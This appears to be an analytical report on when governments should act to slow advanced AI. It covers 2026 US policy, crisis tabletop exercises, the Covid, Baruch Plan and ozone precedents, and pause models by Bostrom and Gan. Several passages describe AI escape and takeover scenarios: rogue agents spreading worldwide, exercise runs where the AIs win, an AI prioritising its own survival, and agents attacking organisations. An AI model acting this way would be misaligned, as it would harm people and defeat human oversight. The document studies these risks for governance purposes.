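The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*, but it was mostly about technology and markets in general. The language later focused more specifically on superintelligence. When the White House published *ICYMI* (2026), a November press release on an interview President Trump gave in Shenzhen, its website listed "Lead the World in SI" (super intelligence) first among its top priorities. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that in September he said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", compared fears of extinction to hoaxes, and opposed cooperating with China because "we're leading by a lot".

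These statements fit the valley well, since they emphasize the value of the prize and dismiss the danger. But Trump may not be thinking of anything like the superintelligence Aschenbrenner describes. If he mainly means better commercial AI, his government is further left on the curve than its language suggests.

The restrictions on new models are harder to classify. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, as saying that Anthropic's chief executive in effect told Washington in April that Mythos was "a cyber weapon". The warning could have drawn attention to the danger of AI itself, but the June order was about keeping models away from foreigners.

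By July the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to sources in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official denied that it approves releases. In September, Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that officials wanted American systems secured before partners saw the models. This request is the clearest example of attention doing harm, because British testers are among the few outsiders who examine frontier models before release. Delaying their access gives the United States time to fix its own software, but removes a check on the models.

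However, a government that cared only about winning probably would not have restricted its own companies. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, complained that if Washington wanted to beat China, its action against Anthropic was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". The restrictions are therefore evidence against the simplest version of the valley, in which security officials only ever speed up AI. They are only weak evidence that the government would restrain superintelligence, because they limited who could use finished models but left companies free to train better ones.

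The September summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping offers some support for the trust dilemma. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the two countries will hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents, though the White House didn't define an incident. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, insisted that the talks must not "drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The agreement doesn't limit either country's research, but the two governments would have had little reason to make it if they saw advanced AI only as a prize to be won.

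China has been more open about the danger of losing control. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI might copy itself and try to seize control from people. A second version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles. These warnings support Katzke and Futerman's hope that both countries could recognise a shared danger. But China is behind, so it would benefit from an American slowdown whether or not its leaders believe the warnings.

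### Is it better to keep governments uninformed?

A government can take some AI risks more seriously than others, so its awareness isn't a single point on the curve. The Trump administration takes AI hacking very seriously and talks to China about incidents, but it dismisses the risk of extinction. Officials may also disagree with one another, and their trust in China can matter as much as their knowledge of AI.

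Nobody has measured the shape of the curve either, because no government has yet moved from one end to the other. Even the heights of the two ends are guesses. Aschenbrenner would presumably draw it rising all the way, because a government in a race would at least protect the model weights.

Even if the valley is real, it may not be a good reason to keep officials in the dark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world's prospects score 50 with an unaware government, 30 with one that races and 80 with one that fully understands the danger. If q is the chance that an informed government gets across the valley, informing it is worthwhile when

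80q + 30(1 − q) > 50,

or when q is above 40 per cent. But an uninformed government may discover the prize by itself. If there is a 70 per cent chance that it does and then races, leaving it alone scores only 36 on average, and informing it is worthwhile when q is above 12 per cent. After Mythos and a presidential summit on super intelligence, 70 per cent looks low for the United States.

An uninformed government also can't start on laws or chip monitoring that take years to prepare. In a crisis, it would depend on AI companies for advice and be more likely to accept the first explanation it heard, which might be that China was to blame.

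People who worry about the valley can instead try to change what officials learn by explaining, before a crisis, that competing with China in AI generally doesn't require racing to superintelligence. They can also develop verification, which would make holding back less risky even for officials who still see China as the main threat.

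## What do exercises and past crises show about timing?

Officials who understand the danger from AI still have to use that knowledge in a crisis. Researchers use tabletop exercises to study how they might do so. In these exercises, players act as presidents, ministers and company heads and respond to an invented emergency. History is another source of evidence, because governments have acted both early and late on other dangers.

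### Playing out an AI crisis

The exercises differ most in when the government gets involved. In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018, governments take part from the first turn. Two teams represent countries and two represent technology companies. Each team has to choose its policy actions before it knows what the others are doing, and it can take only two a turn, so attention is scarce, as it is in a real cabinet.

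*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games, played for almost 200 hours in total between 2020 and 2024. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, and these repeatedly came under strain. Races between teams made the games less stable, and unexpected crises could completely change their course. The organisers concluded that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Governments that get involved early can negotiate agreements, but they then have to maintain them.

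The exercise behind *AI 2027* starts much later, in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen it. The organisers chose this date partly because they thought major government intervention was unlikely before then, though the order to Anthropic came ten months before that date. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the group has run the exercise more than 30 times, in four-hour sessions with 8 to 14 players. Kokotajlo and colleagues say about 25 exercises informed the scenario.

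The players can still try extreme measures, but most runs end with superintelligence anyway. Some governments fail to pay attention and leave the leading company in charge. Cyberattacks happen in every run, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs have ended in a world war.

Players have also tried versions in which one government is competent and badly frightened from the start. In one run, a frightened United States arranged a pause, and people easily kept control. In another, a frightened China had about nine months before superintelligence and little to offer a rival that was ahead and didn't want to stop, and the AIs won. Two runs prove very little, but they fit the view that the leader's willingness to stop matters more than the follower's.

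In RAND's exercises, the government gets involved later still, once a crisis has begun. Each exercise lasts two hours, with players advising the president as members of the National Security Council. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the first year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run four times with 50 participants in all. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. If it was China, players wanted to mobilise around Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both. A week later, they learn that AI agents are responsible and have spread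 around the world.

Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But players didn't know which machines they could shut down, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so far. They wanted a detailed plan, experts who could analyse an AI quickly, and backup systems, all of which somebody would have had to prepare before the attack.

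In another scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then says it already has. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found over six runs that players' advice depended on how much time they thought was left. A short deadline made players act faster, but they still disagreed about what to do. Those who expected a lasting advantage for whoever reached AGI first wanted aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

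RAND's largest published set of exercises covers a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants, who ranked better disease surveillance and early warning as their top need.

European officials had similar trouble in the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Germany, the Netherlands and France each held one exercise, with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model funded by the players' own government, for cyberattacks. In the first turn, the government can still put pressure on the developer, but doing so means admitting its own mistake. In the second, the government loses that leverage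 because a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards. Officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis. They came away wanting thresholds agreed in advance and a way to judge a model's risks without relying on its developer.

### What the exercises can't show

For the Robot Insurgency runs, RAND chose people who already knew or cared about AI policy. This makes for better discussion, but it makes the results a weaker guide to how a cabinet that has never thought about the subject would act. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and only 17 were current or former officials. One run had a single official among its 12 players. The lessons from Intelligence Rising come from three senior facilitators looking back on their own games.

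The rules of an exercise also determine much of its result. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls playing the AI in the AI Futures Project's exercise. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which the AI improved at the pace the organisers had forecast. A dice roll decided the AI's values, and Adler's roll gave him an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. When governments run out of time in such a game, it is partly because the organisers decided beforehand how much time they would have. Intelligence Rising is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk as well as to explore the future.

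RAND designed its exercises on the assumption that American policy will develop mostly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for much to happen in advance. That may well be right, but this design means the exercises can't test whether earlier restriction would have prevented the crisis. The organisers could learn more by giving only half the groups an agreed trigger and a tested shutdown plan, then comparing the results.

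The exercises are more convincing about which tools governments lack than about how a crisis would end. American and European officials faced different emergencies in the exercises, but both groups wanted independent technical experts and plans agreed in advance. Players can discover that they lack a phone number or a legal power even if the scenario is far-fetched.

### What one week cost in March 2020

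Unlike the exercises, the Covid-19 pandemic has yielded a numerical estimate of the harm caused by delay. Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University published it in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020). They fitted an epidemic model to cases and deaths in every American county and estimated how much transmission dropped after people began social distancing in mid-March. They then reran the model with the same drop one or two weeks earlier.

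The version they released in May 2020 gives these results for deaths up to 3 May:

| Start of distancing | Deaths by 3 May | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March, as happened | About 65,000 | None |
| One week earlier | About 29,000 | 36,000 (55 per cent) |
| Two weeks earlier | About 11,000 | 54,000 (83 per cent) |

The first week of delay cost about 18,000 lives and the second about 36,000. This is how exponential growth works. If harm doubles every d days, a delay of τ days multiplies it by

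2^(τ/d).

The figures in the table imply a doubling time of five to six days, so each week of waiting more than doubled the toll. If the harm had grown by a fixed amount each week, a second week of waiting would have added no more than the first. Exponential growth is also easy to underestimate at the start, when the numbers are small and waiting another week looks harmless. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) quotes a later verdict that "February 2020 was a lost month".

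The main weakness of such models is that they assume people would have changed their behaviour just as much if the order had come earlier. On 1 March, the start date in the two-week case, Americans had only just heard of the country's first known death from the virus, and many would probably have ignored an order to stay at home. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile-phone data in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020) to compare neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits to businesses fell by 60 per cent, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. Most people stayed away by choice, partly because they could see others dying. The modelled death count also stops on 3 May, so some of the deaths counted as avoided might only have been delayed. Acting a week earlier would therefore probably have saved fewer than 36,000 lives, though the number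 could still have been very large.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that the case for a forceful measure can weaken as evidence accumulates. Closing a border works best before a virus has crossed it, when officials know least, and may be pointless by the time they are sure. AI failures could spread in a similar way if many services depended on one faulty model.

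The strength of the comparison depends on what is growing. Epoch AI's best guess is that methods improve tenfold a year. At that rate, the cost of building a dangerous model falls in four or five months by about the same factor as American deaths rose with each week of delay. But a cheaper model isn't itself a harm, and the danger may stay close to zero until somebody builds the model and then jump. In that case, most delays would do no harm and one would do a great deal, and governments might have no equivalent of the daily case counts that health officials could follow.

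### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments tried to control the atomic bomb less than a year after its first use. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous activities, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

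Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying the weapons first and setting up controls afterwards. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required Stalin to admit foreign inspectors and stop his own project while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified time, whereas Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm without knowing what was happening in Soviet laboratories. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific.

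The plan failed at the United Nations, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that effective treaties came only after two decades of escalation and the Cuban Missile Crisis.

In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach Stalin before the bomb was ready, so that talks wouldn't begin with only one side armed, but they refused. An approach then would have avoided the argument over who disarms first, but Stalin would still have disliked inspectors, and his spies had already told him about the project. The American monopoly on the bomb made agreement harder in 1946, but it is much less clear that agreement would have been possible without it.

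### The ozone agreements of 1985 and 1987

The ozone layer is the usual example of governments acting in time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone.

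In March 1985, countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to do research and share information but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Scientists were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic hole, and the decisive measurements came out only after the signing.

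Several things made this possible. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits in 1986. American firms had already lost the spray-can market at home, so they preferred a rule that also bound their foreign competitors. Companies were close to having substitutes. The Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. It also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply.

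The first limits were also modest and easy to tighten. The Protocol required regular scientific reviews, and members could deepen the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs entirely instead of halving them. In the 2009 paper *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Paul Newman and colleagues estimated that unchecked growth in CFCs would have destroyed two thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. This estimate also comes from a model of events that didn't happen, although ozone chemistry is better understood than how Americans behave when they are afraid.

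A credible prospect of regulation helped produce the substitutes that made restriction cheap. DuPont cut back its search for them around 1980, when regulation began to look unlikely, and revived it in 1986, when limits looked likely again.

### How AI compares with both

| Feature | Atomic weapons, 1946 | CFCs, 1985–87 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Enormous | Almost none | Large, and perhaps decisive |
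| Position of the main rivals | One has the weapon | Lead hardly matters | Both have strong models; the United States is ahead |
| Evidence of harm | Two destroyed cities | Sound theory, then a measured loss | Real incidents; catastrophe disputed |
| Substitutes | None for a deterrent | Nearly ready | Existing and narrow AI, for some purposes |
| Producers | Governments | A few companies with other products | A few companies that depend on AI |
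| Ways to catch cheats | Inspectors on foreign soil | Trade records and air samples | Chip records and inspectors; little for copied models |

AI is closer to the bomb in military value, which is probably the most important row. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, Washington and Beijing face the same problem as the Baruch Plan, which is who takes the first risk. If AI mostly makes economies richer, an agreement would be more like the Montreal Protocol. However, the rivals are more evenly matched than in 1946. The Soviet Union had no bombs to give up, while China has frontier developers, so both countries could accept the same limit at the same time. They would no longer be evenly matched if one pulled far ahead, which is a reason to negotiate before that happens.

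The supply of chips looks more like the supply of CFCs, since a few firms control it. But secret CFC production could be detected because the gases escaped into the air, where anyone could sample them. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. A data centre training a forbidden model releases nothing similar. DuPont could also sell its CFC customers a replacement, whereas an AI company under a strict limit would have to give up the better models its investors are paying for.

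Like the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 provides for exchanging information but sets no limits. The convention mattered because binding limits followed thirty months later. By then the Antarctic ozone hole had alarmed the public, and governments already had a treaty to add the limits to.

### Why famous failures mislead

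Anyone looking for lessons about timing will find disasters first. The GW Regulatory Studies Center draws lessons from the first major internet worm, Covid-19, the birth of gene-edited babies and the Baruch Plan, all cases where governments acted late or failed. In each case, somebody gave a warning or could have. A list like this can't show how often warnings turn out to be wrong, because people forget most of the dangers that never arrived.

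Suppose scientists raise 100 alarms, 10 of them justified, and governments ignore all 100. Historians will write about the 10, and their readers will conclude that ignoring an alarm is always a mistake, although it was the right choice 90 times. Acting on all 100 could still be worthwhile, but only if each disaster did more than ten times as much harm as each precaution.

Some false alarms are documented. In 1976 a new swine flu killed one American soldier, and the government, fearing a repeat of 1918, vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The pandemic never came. Officials stopped the campaign when they found that the vaccine was causing a rare form of paralysis in roughly one person in 100,000. Buying the vaccine early was sensible, but they could have stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread before giving it to people.

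Successes are also hard to see, because when a government prevents a disaster, there is no disaster to show what it prevented. Some people now treat the ozone hole as a false alarm, when it is closing because countries stopped making the gases that caused it. Leaving out such cases makes early action look rarer and less effective than it is. It also looks less wasteful than it is if false alarms are left out. Exercises also favor early action, as the famous failures do. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the emergency always happens, so players always wish someone had prepared for it.

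## What do mathematical models say about when to slow down?

A government can use a mathematical model to work out how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one disaster, which it can't learn from past cases. But someone must first estimate how likely and how harmful each outcome is, and for AI most of these estimates are guesses. The models are still useful for finding which guesses most affect the advice and how far each would have to change to reverse it.

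### An example of option value

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to decide later. A small example with invented numbers shows how it applies to AI.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe unless the government restricts it. The catastrophe would cost 100 units and the restriction costs 5. A government that restricts AI now pays 5 and is safe. A government that waits until it knows the truth pays nothing if AI turns out to be harmless. If AI turns out to be dangerous, a restriction still works with probability q, which falls over time as chips spread and training methods improve. The expected cost of waiting is

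0.1 × [5q + 100(1 − q)].

Waiting leads to a loss of 1.45 if q is 0.9, far less than the loss from acting now, and 5.25 if q is 0.5, slightly more than the loss from acting now. The two policies lead to the same loss when q is about 0.53.

The government can also spend money to raise q. Suppose that inspectors and chip records cost 0.5 and raise q from 0.5 to 0.9. Waiting then costs 1.45, which brings the total to 1.95. This is less than half the cost of either restricting now or waiting unprepared.

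Preparation is worthwhile here because each 0.1 added to q lowers the expected loss by 0.95, so preparation that itself adds 0.5 to the loss only has to raise q by a little more than 0.05. But the result depends on the chance of danger. If that chance is 1 per cent, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the expected loss by only 0.38, which is less than the 0.5 that preparation adds. If it is above about 31 per cent, restricting AI at once gives a lower expected loss than preparing and waiting. If it is below 5 per cent, waiting is better than restricting at once, even when a later restriction would never work.

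The example also assumes that people will learn the truth before any catastrophe, without having to do anything or give anything up to learn it. Much of the published work examines what happens when this assumption fails.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might do great harm. In their model, sectors can adopt it at different times. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted it can't return to their older methods. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

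The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible harm is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because sectors that can't reverse adoption then have more to lose. Companies that don't pay for all the harm they cause adopt the technology too quickly. Charging every sector the same tax helps but generally isn't enough.

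The main weakness is that people in this model learn by waiting, however little they use the technology. If they learn mostly through use, slow adoption also slows the learning that was supposed to justify it. The model is also about adoption, so it is of little use to a government dealing with a danger that arises while a company is still developing an AI in-house.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that is either good or bad. A company finds out which by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up is irreversible. Time can reveal things that scale alone can't, such as a side effect that takes years to appear. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain.

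The regulator could respond with taxes, fixed caps or more complicated rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive limit does best in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however reckless it is. The regulator works out how far it would itself scale the technology, given the evidence so far, and forbids the company to go further. The company can do as it likes below that limit, which moves as new evidence arrives.

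An example with invented numbers shows why a regulator only has to stop a company from scaling up too fast, and doesn't have to push it to go faster. Suppose that society gains 10 from scaling up if the technology is good and loses 40 if it is bad, while the company gains or loses 10. Society should go ahead only if the chance of a bad technology is below 20 per cent, but the company will go ahead at anything below 50 per cent. If the company holds back by choice, it must think the chance is above 50 per cent, and society would want it to hold back too.

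Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among rules with this worst-case guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have a reason to replace later. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to give in may push ahead to force a change.

The guarantee holds even if the regulator knows little about the company, but the regulator still needs a starting estimate of how dangerous the technology is, and someone has to decide how bad the harm would be. The model includes only one company and no foreign rival, and it assumes the regulator can enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it. They think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because further scaling taught people a lot and did no significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, before the public learned that OpenAI's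 agents had attacked other organisations.

### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom argues against never building superintelligence by comparing it to risky surgery. He also calculates how long to wait before building it if safety research reduces the risk each year.

Let p₀ be the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if people launched it today, and r the rate at which safety research lowers that chance. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which Bostrom sets at 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. The delay that gives people alive today the longest expected lives is

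t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It produces these delays:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

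The optimal delay is longest when the initial risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is very fast, researchers finish most of the work within a year or two. If progress is very slow, more people die of other causes during the wait than the extra safety saves, unless the initial risk is extreme.

Bostrom doubts that safety research will progress at a steady rate. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real system before anyone deploys it widely and use it to help with their work. He assumes this would bring weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years of moderate progress, and very little after that.

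On these assumptions, Bostrom concludes that the best time to pause is just after developers have built AGI and before they deploy it. The best length is usually between a few months and a few years. In some versions of the model, it is worth speeding up development to reach this productive stage sooner.

He then adds safety tests. An AI with a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 60 per cent of the time, so very dangerous systems fail repeatedly, although the tests can rarely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The best plan in this version is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

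The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits "swift to harbor" better than it fits the pause that follows. But Bostrom's numbers do favour speed, partly because he counts extinction as the loss of the about eight billion people alive now and leaves out later generations. He had planned a second analysis that included them, and he warns readers not to fixate on the figures.

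The averaging is also open to objection, because most people would refuse a bargain in which 97 per cent of the population were certain to die so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. In the simplest version of the model, that bargain is equivalent to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies.

Bostrom considers that ordinary death rates might rise around the arrival of AGI, but he assumes that the AI can cause a catastrophe only when people launch it. This leaves out the risk that the AI might escape while researchers are testing it, which is the more important omission for the timing of a pause. The more dangerous an unreleased AI is, the weaker the case for building it quickly and then pausing.

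The result also depends on who pauses. Bostrom thinks a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead is less likely to do harm than a government moratorium, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A moratorium might exempt national security work, which would push research into secret military projects with less oversight. But he admits that the leader's advantage is only a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses that are optimal in his model.

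### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts the danger from an AI that people are holding back. He imagines a regulator that promises never to let the risk of catastrophe exceed a fixed monthly ceiling, and never to delay any level of AI capability by more than 12 months, since a longer delay would let a rival overtake. The regulator has to make both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

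In Gan's model, danger comes from two sources. State hazard is the danger of having an AI model of a given strength in operation, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of creating a stronger AI model, and it depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how long the advance takes. Slowing down therefore does not reduce the total step hazard, and it increases the total state hazard because each AI model operates for longer.

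Delay makes the world safer only if people use it to learn. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that protects every later model. The hazard at any moment is

[h + k × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of knowledge. Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

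For his main scenario, Gan borrows numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control. Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 per cent for each of three leading companies. The regulator then faces the following arithmetic:

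1. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. (A hazard is a rate, so it can be more than 1. At 2.82 a month, the average wait for a catastrophe would be about eleven days.)
2. Cutting the hazard 57-fold takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If the company spends all its computing power on safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
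4. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 months of takeoff plus 12 months of delay.

If safety research is less than 57 per cent (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises, even one that reorders the work or adds pauses, because the company can't produce the necessary knowledge in time. Even at 57 per cent, the company would need all its computing power for safety, leaving none to develop AI, so productivity must be somewhat higher for a policy to work.

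### Learning first, then developing

In Gan's solution, the company first spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research, without improving its models. It then develops them as it would have at full speed, exactly 12 months late.

This works because the supply of computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, so after a year the company has four times as much. Development that would have taken half its computing power now takes an eighth, and the company can use the other seven eighths for more safety research.

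The policy meets both guarantees if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. Between 57 and 69 per cent, it is unknown whether any policy would succeed. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe under the policy is 8 per cent. At full speed, the chance is 75 per cent even if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, and it would be higher at 69 per cent.

Customers, however, get no AI services for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. The company would also have no revenue in that time, so somebody else would need to pay for its chips. If the regulator has good evidence that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, a version with a smaller loss to customers is enough. The company learns for 7.5 months and then uses 39 per cent of its computing power for customers. Customers lose 4.1 per cent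 of the five-year value, though about half of the value over the first two years. The chance of catastrophe is again 8 per cent.

### Why a late pause can't repair an earlier breach

At full speed, the hazard in Gan's scenario passes the ceiling after 13.1 months, and three quarters of the total risk falls in the last three months. A regulator that orders a pause in month 14 can still make later models safer, but it has already broken its promise to keep the monthly risk below that ceiling, and nothing the company learns afterwards can undo the danger people have already faced.

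Late pauses also buy less. If the company then resumes the path it was on, a short pause lowers the total hazard by roughly

mA − w

for each month it lasts. Here m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model running. At the start of takeoff, the result is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It becomes negative after 15.9 months if safety research continues at its usual pace. By then the current model is so dangerous that running it for another month does more harm than a month of learning can prevent. Gan doesn't consider switching the model off and going back to a weaker one, which would remove much of this cost.

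Bostrom favours pausing late because he expects stronger AIs to make safety research more productive. Gan tests this by modelling a 12-month pause that moves research computing power into safety. He also tests the case where half the knowledge gained from early models no longer applies to the strongest ones. The risk without a pause is 75 per cent in every row.

| Productivity of safety research at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if it starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
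|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

A substantially later start is best only if both of Gan's changes apply, and even then it lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than an early start. A regulator that isn't sure which row applies therefore loses little by starting early. However, month 0 in this scenario is when AI has already automated all of a company's programming. Gan's early pause and Bostrom's late one both happen after AI has become very capable, so neither calculation is evidence for a pause several years before that.

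A monthly ceiling can also leave the regulator with little room for error. Under the assumptions of the last row, no 12-month pause of this kind keeps the hazard below 0.0492 a month. If the regulator relaxes the ceiling to 0.15, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8, a window of about ten weeks that the regulator would have to recognise while it was open. If the pause starts earlier, the company doesn't learn enough to protect the final models, and if it starts later, the company has already broken the ceiling.

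### Which of Gan's numbers are judgements?

Five of the inputs are judgements that the AI Futures Project offered as an example. They are the 18-month takeoff, the 75 per cent risk, the three leading companies, the one year that a rival would need to catch up, and a fall in risk to about 40 per cent under good regulation. Gan chose other inputs for illustration, including how a company divides its computing power.

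Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this sense. Gan infers it by assuming that the good regulation in the example is equivalent to a 12-month pause, then calculating how productive research must be for such a pause to cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. On this calculation, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. The threshold of 0.57 therefore means 57 per cent of that figure, which is derived from two guesses.

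Many people would assume a lower risk. Gan cites one group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 per cent. When he reruns the scenario with lower risks, the threshold stays at 0.57, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 25 per cent and the regulator kept the original ceiling, the same arithmetic would give a threshold of about 0.35, and both promises would be much easier to keep.

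The ceiling also protects less than it appears to. A hazard of 0.0492 a month, sustained for all 30 months, would add up to a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. The risk in Gan's scenario is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time. A regulator that wanted to limit the total risk would do better to cap it directly.

Finally, the company in the model always obeys, and the rival's only role is to set a deadline. A real regulator would have to measure the hazard, which nobody can yet do reliably, and distinguish safety research from capability research, although the two often overlap.

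### Four ways to pace development

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A week later, the AI Futures Project wrote its August proposals, which the United States would at first carry out alone.

| Proposal | Example | What enforcement needs |
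|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers | Little preparation |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors with extensive access to the companies |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors who can recognise AI research |
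| Cap on risk | Less than a 1% existential risk per company per month | Several independent assessors with the access of an employee |

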